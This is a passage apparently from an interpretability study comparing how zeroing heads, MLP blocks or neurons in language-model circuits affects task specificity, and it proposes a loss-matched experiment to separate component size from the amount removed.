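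The effects of component size and the number of components removed are hard to separate. Bair and colleagues zeroed five heads, while Li and Subramani zeroed circuits of about 60 components in the same model, many of them MLP blocks. When Li and Subramani limited the circuits to the top 1% of components instead of the top 10%, the addition circuit became specific in most models. Raising the share of neurons removed from 10% to 30% reduced the average specificity gap from 29.4 to 18.1 points with EAP-IG, and from 26.8 to 14.8 with RelP. Larger removals are thus less specific even when the type of component stays the same.

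This can't explain the whole difference, because at 10% a neuron circuit is usually a far smaller part of the model than a circuit of heads and MLP blocks, yet removing it does comparable damage to its own task. To measure the effect of component size alone, an experimenter could choose sets of heads, MLP blocks and neurons whose removal raises the loss on ordinary text by the same amount, then compare how unevenly removing each set harms the six tasks.
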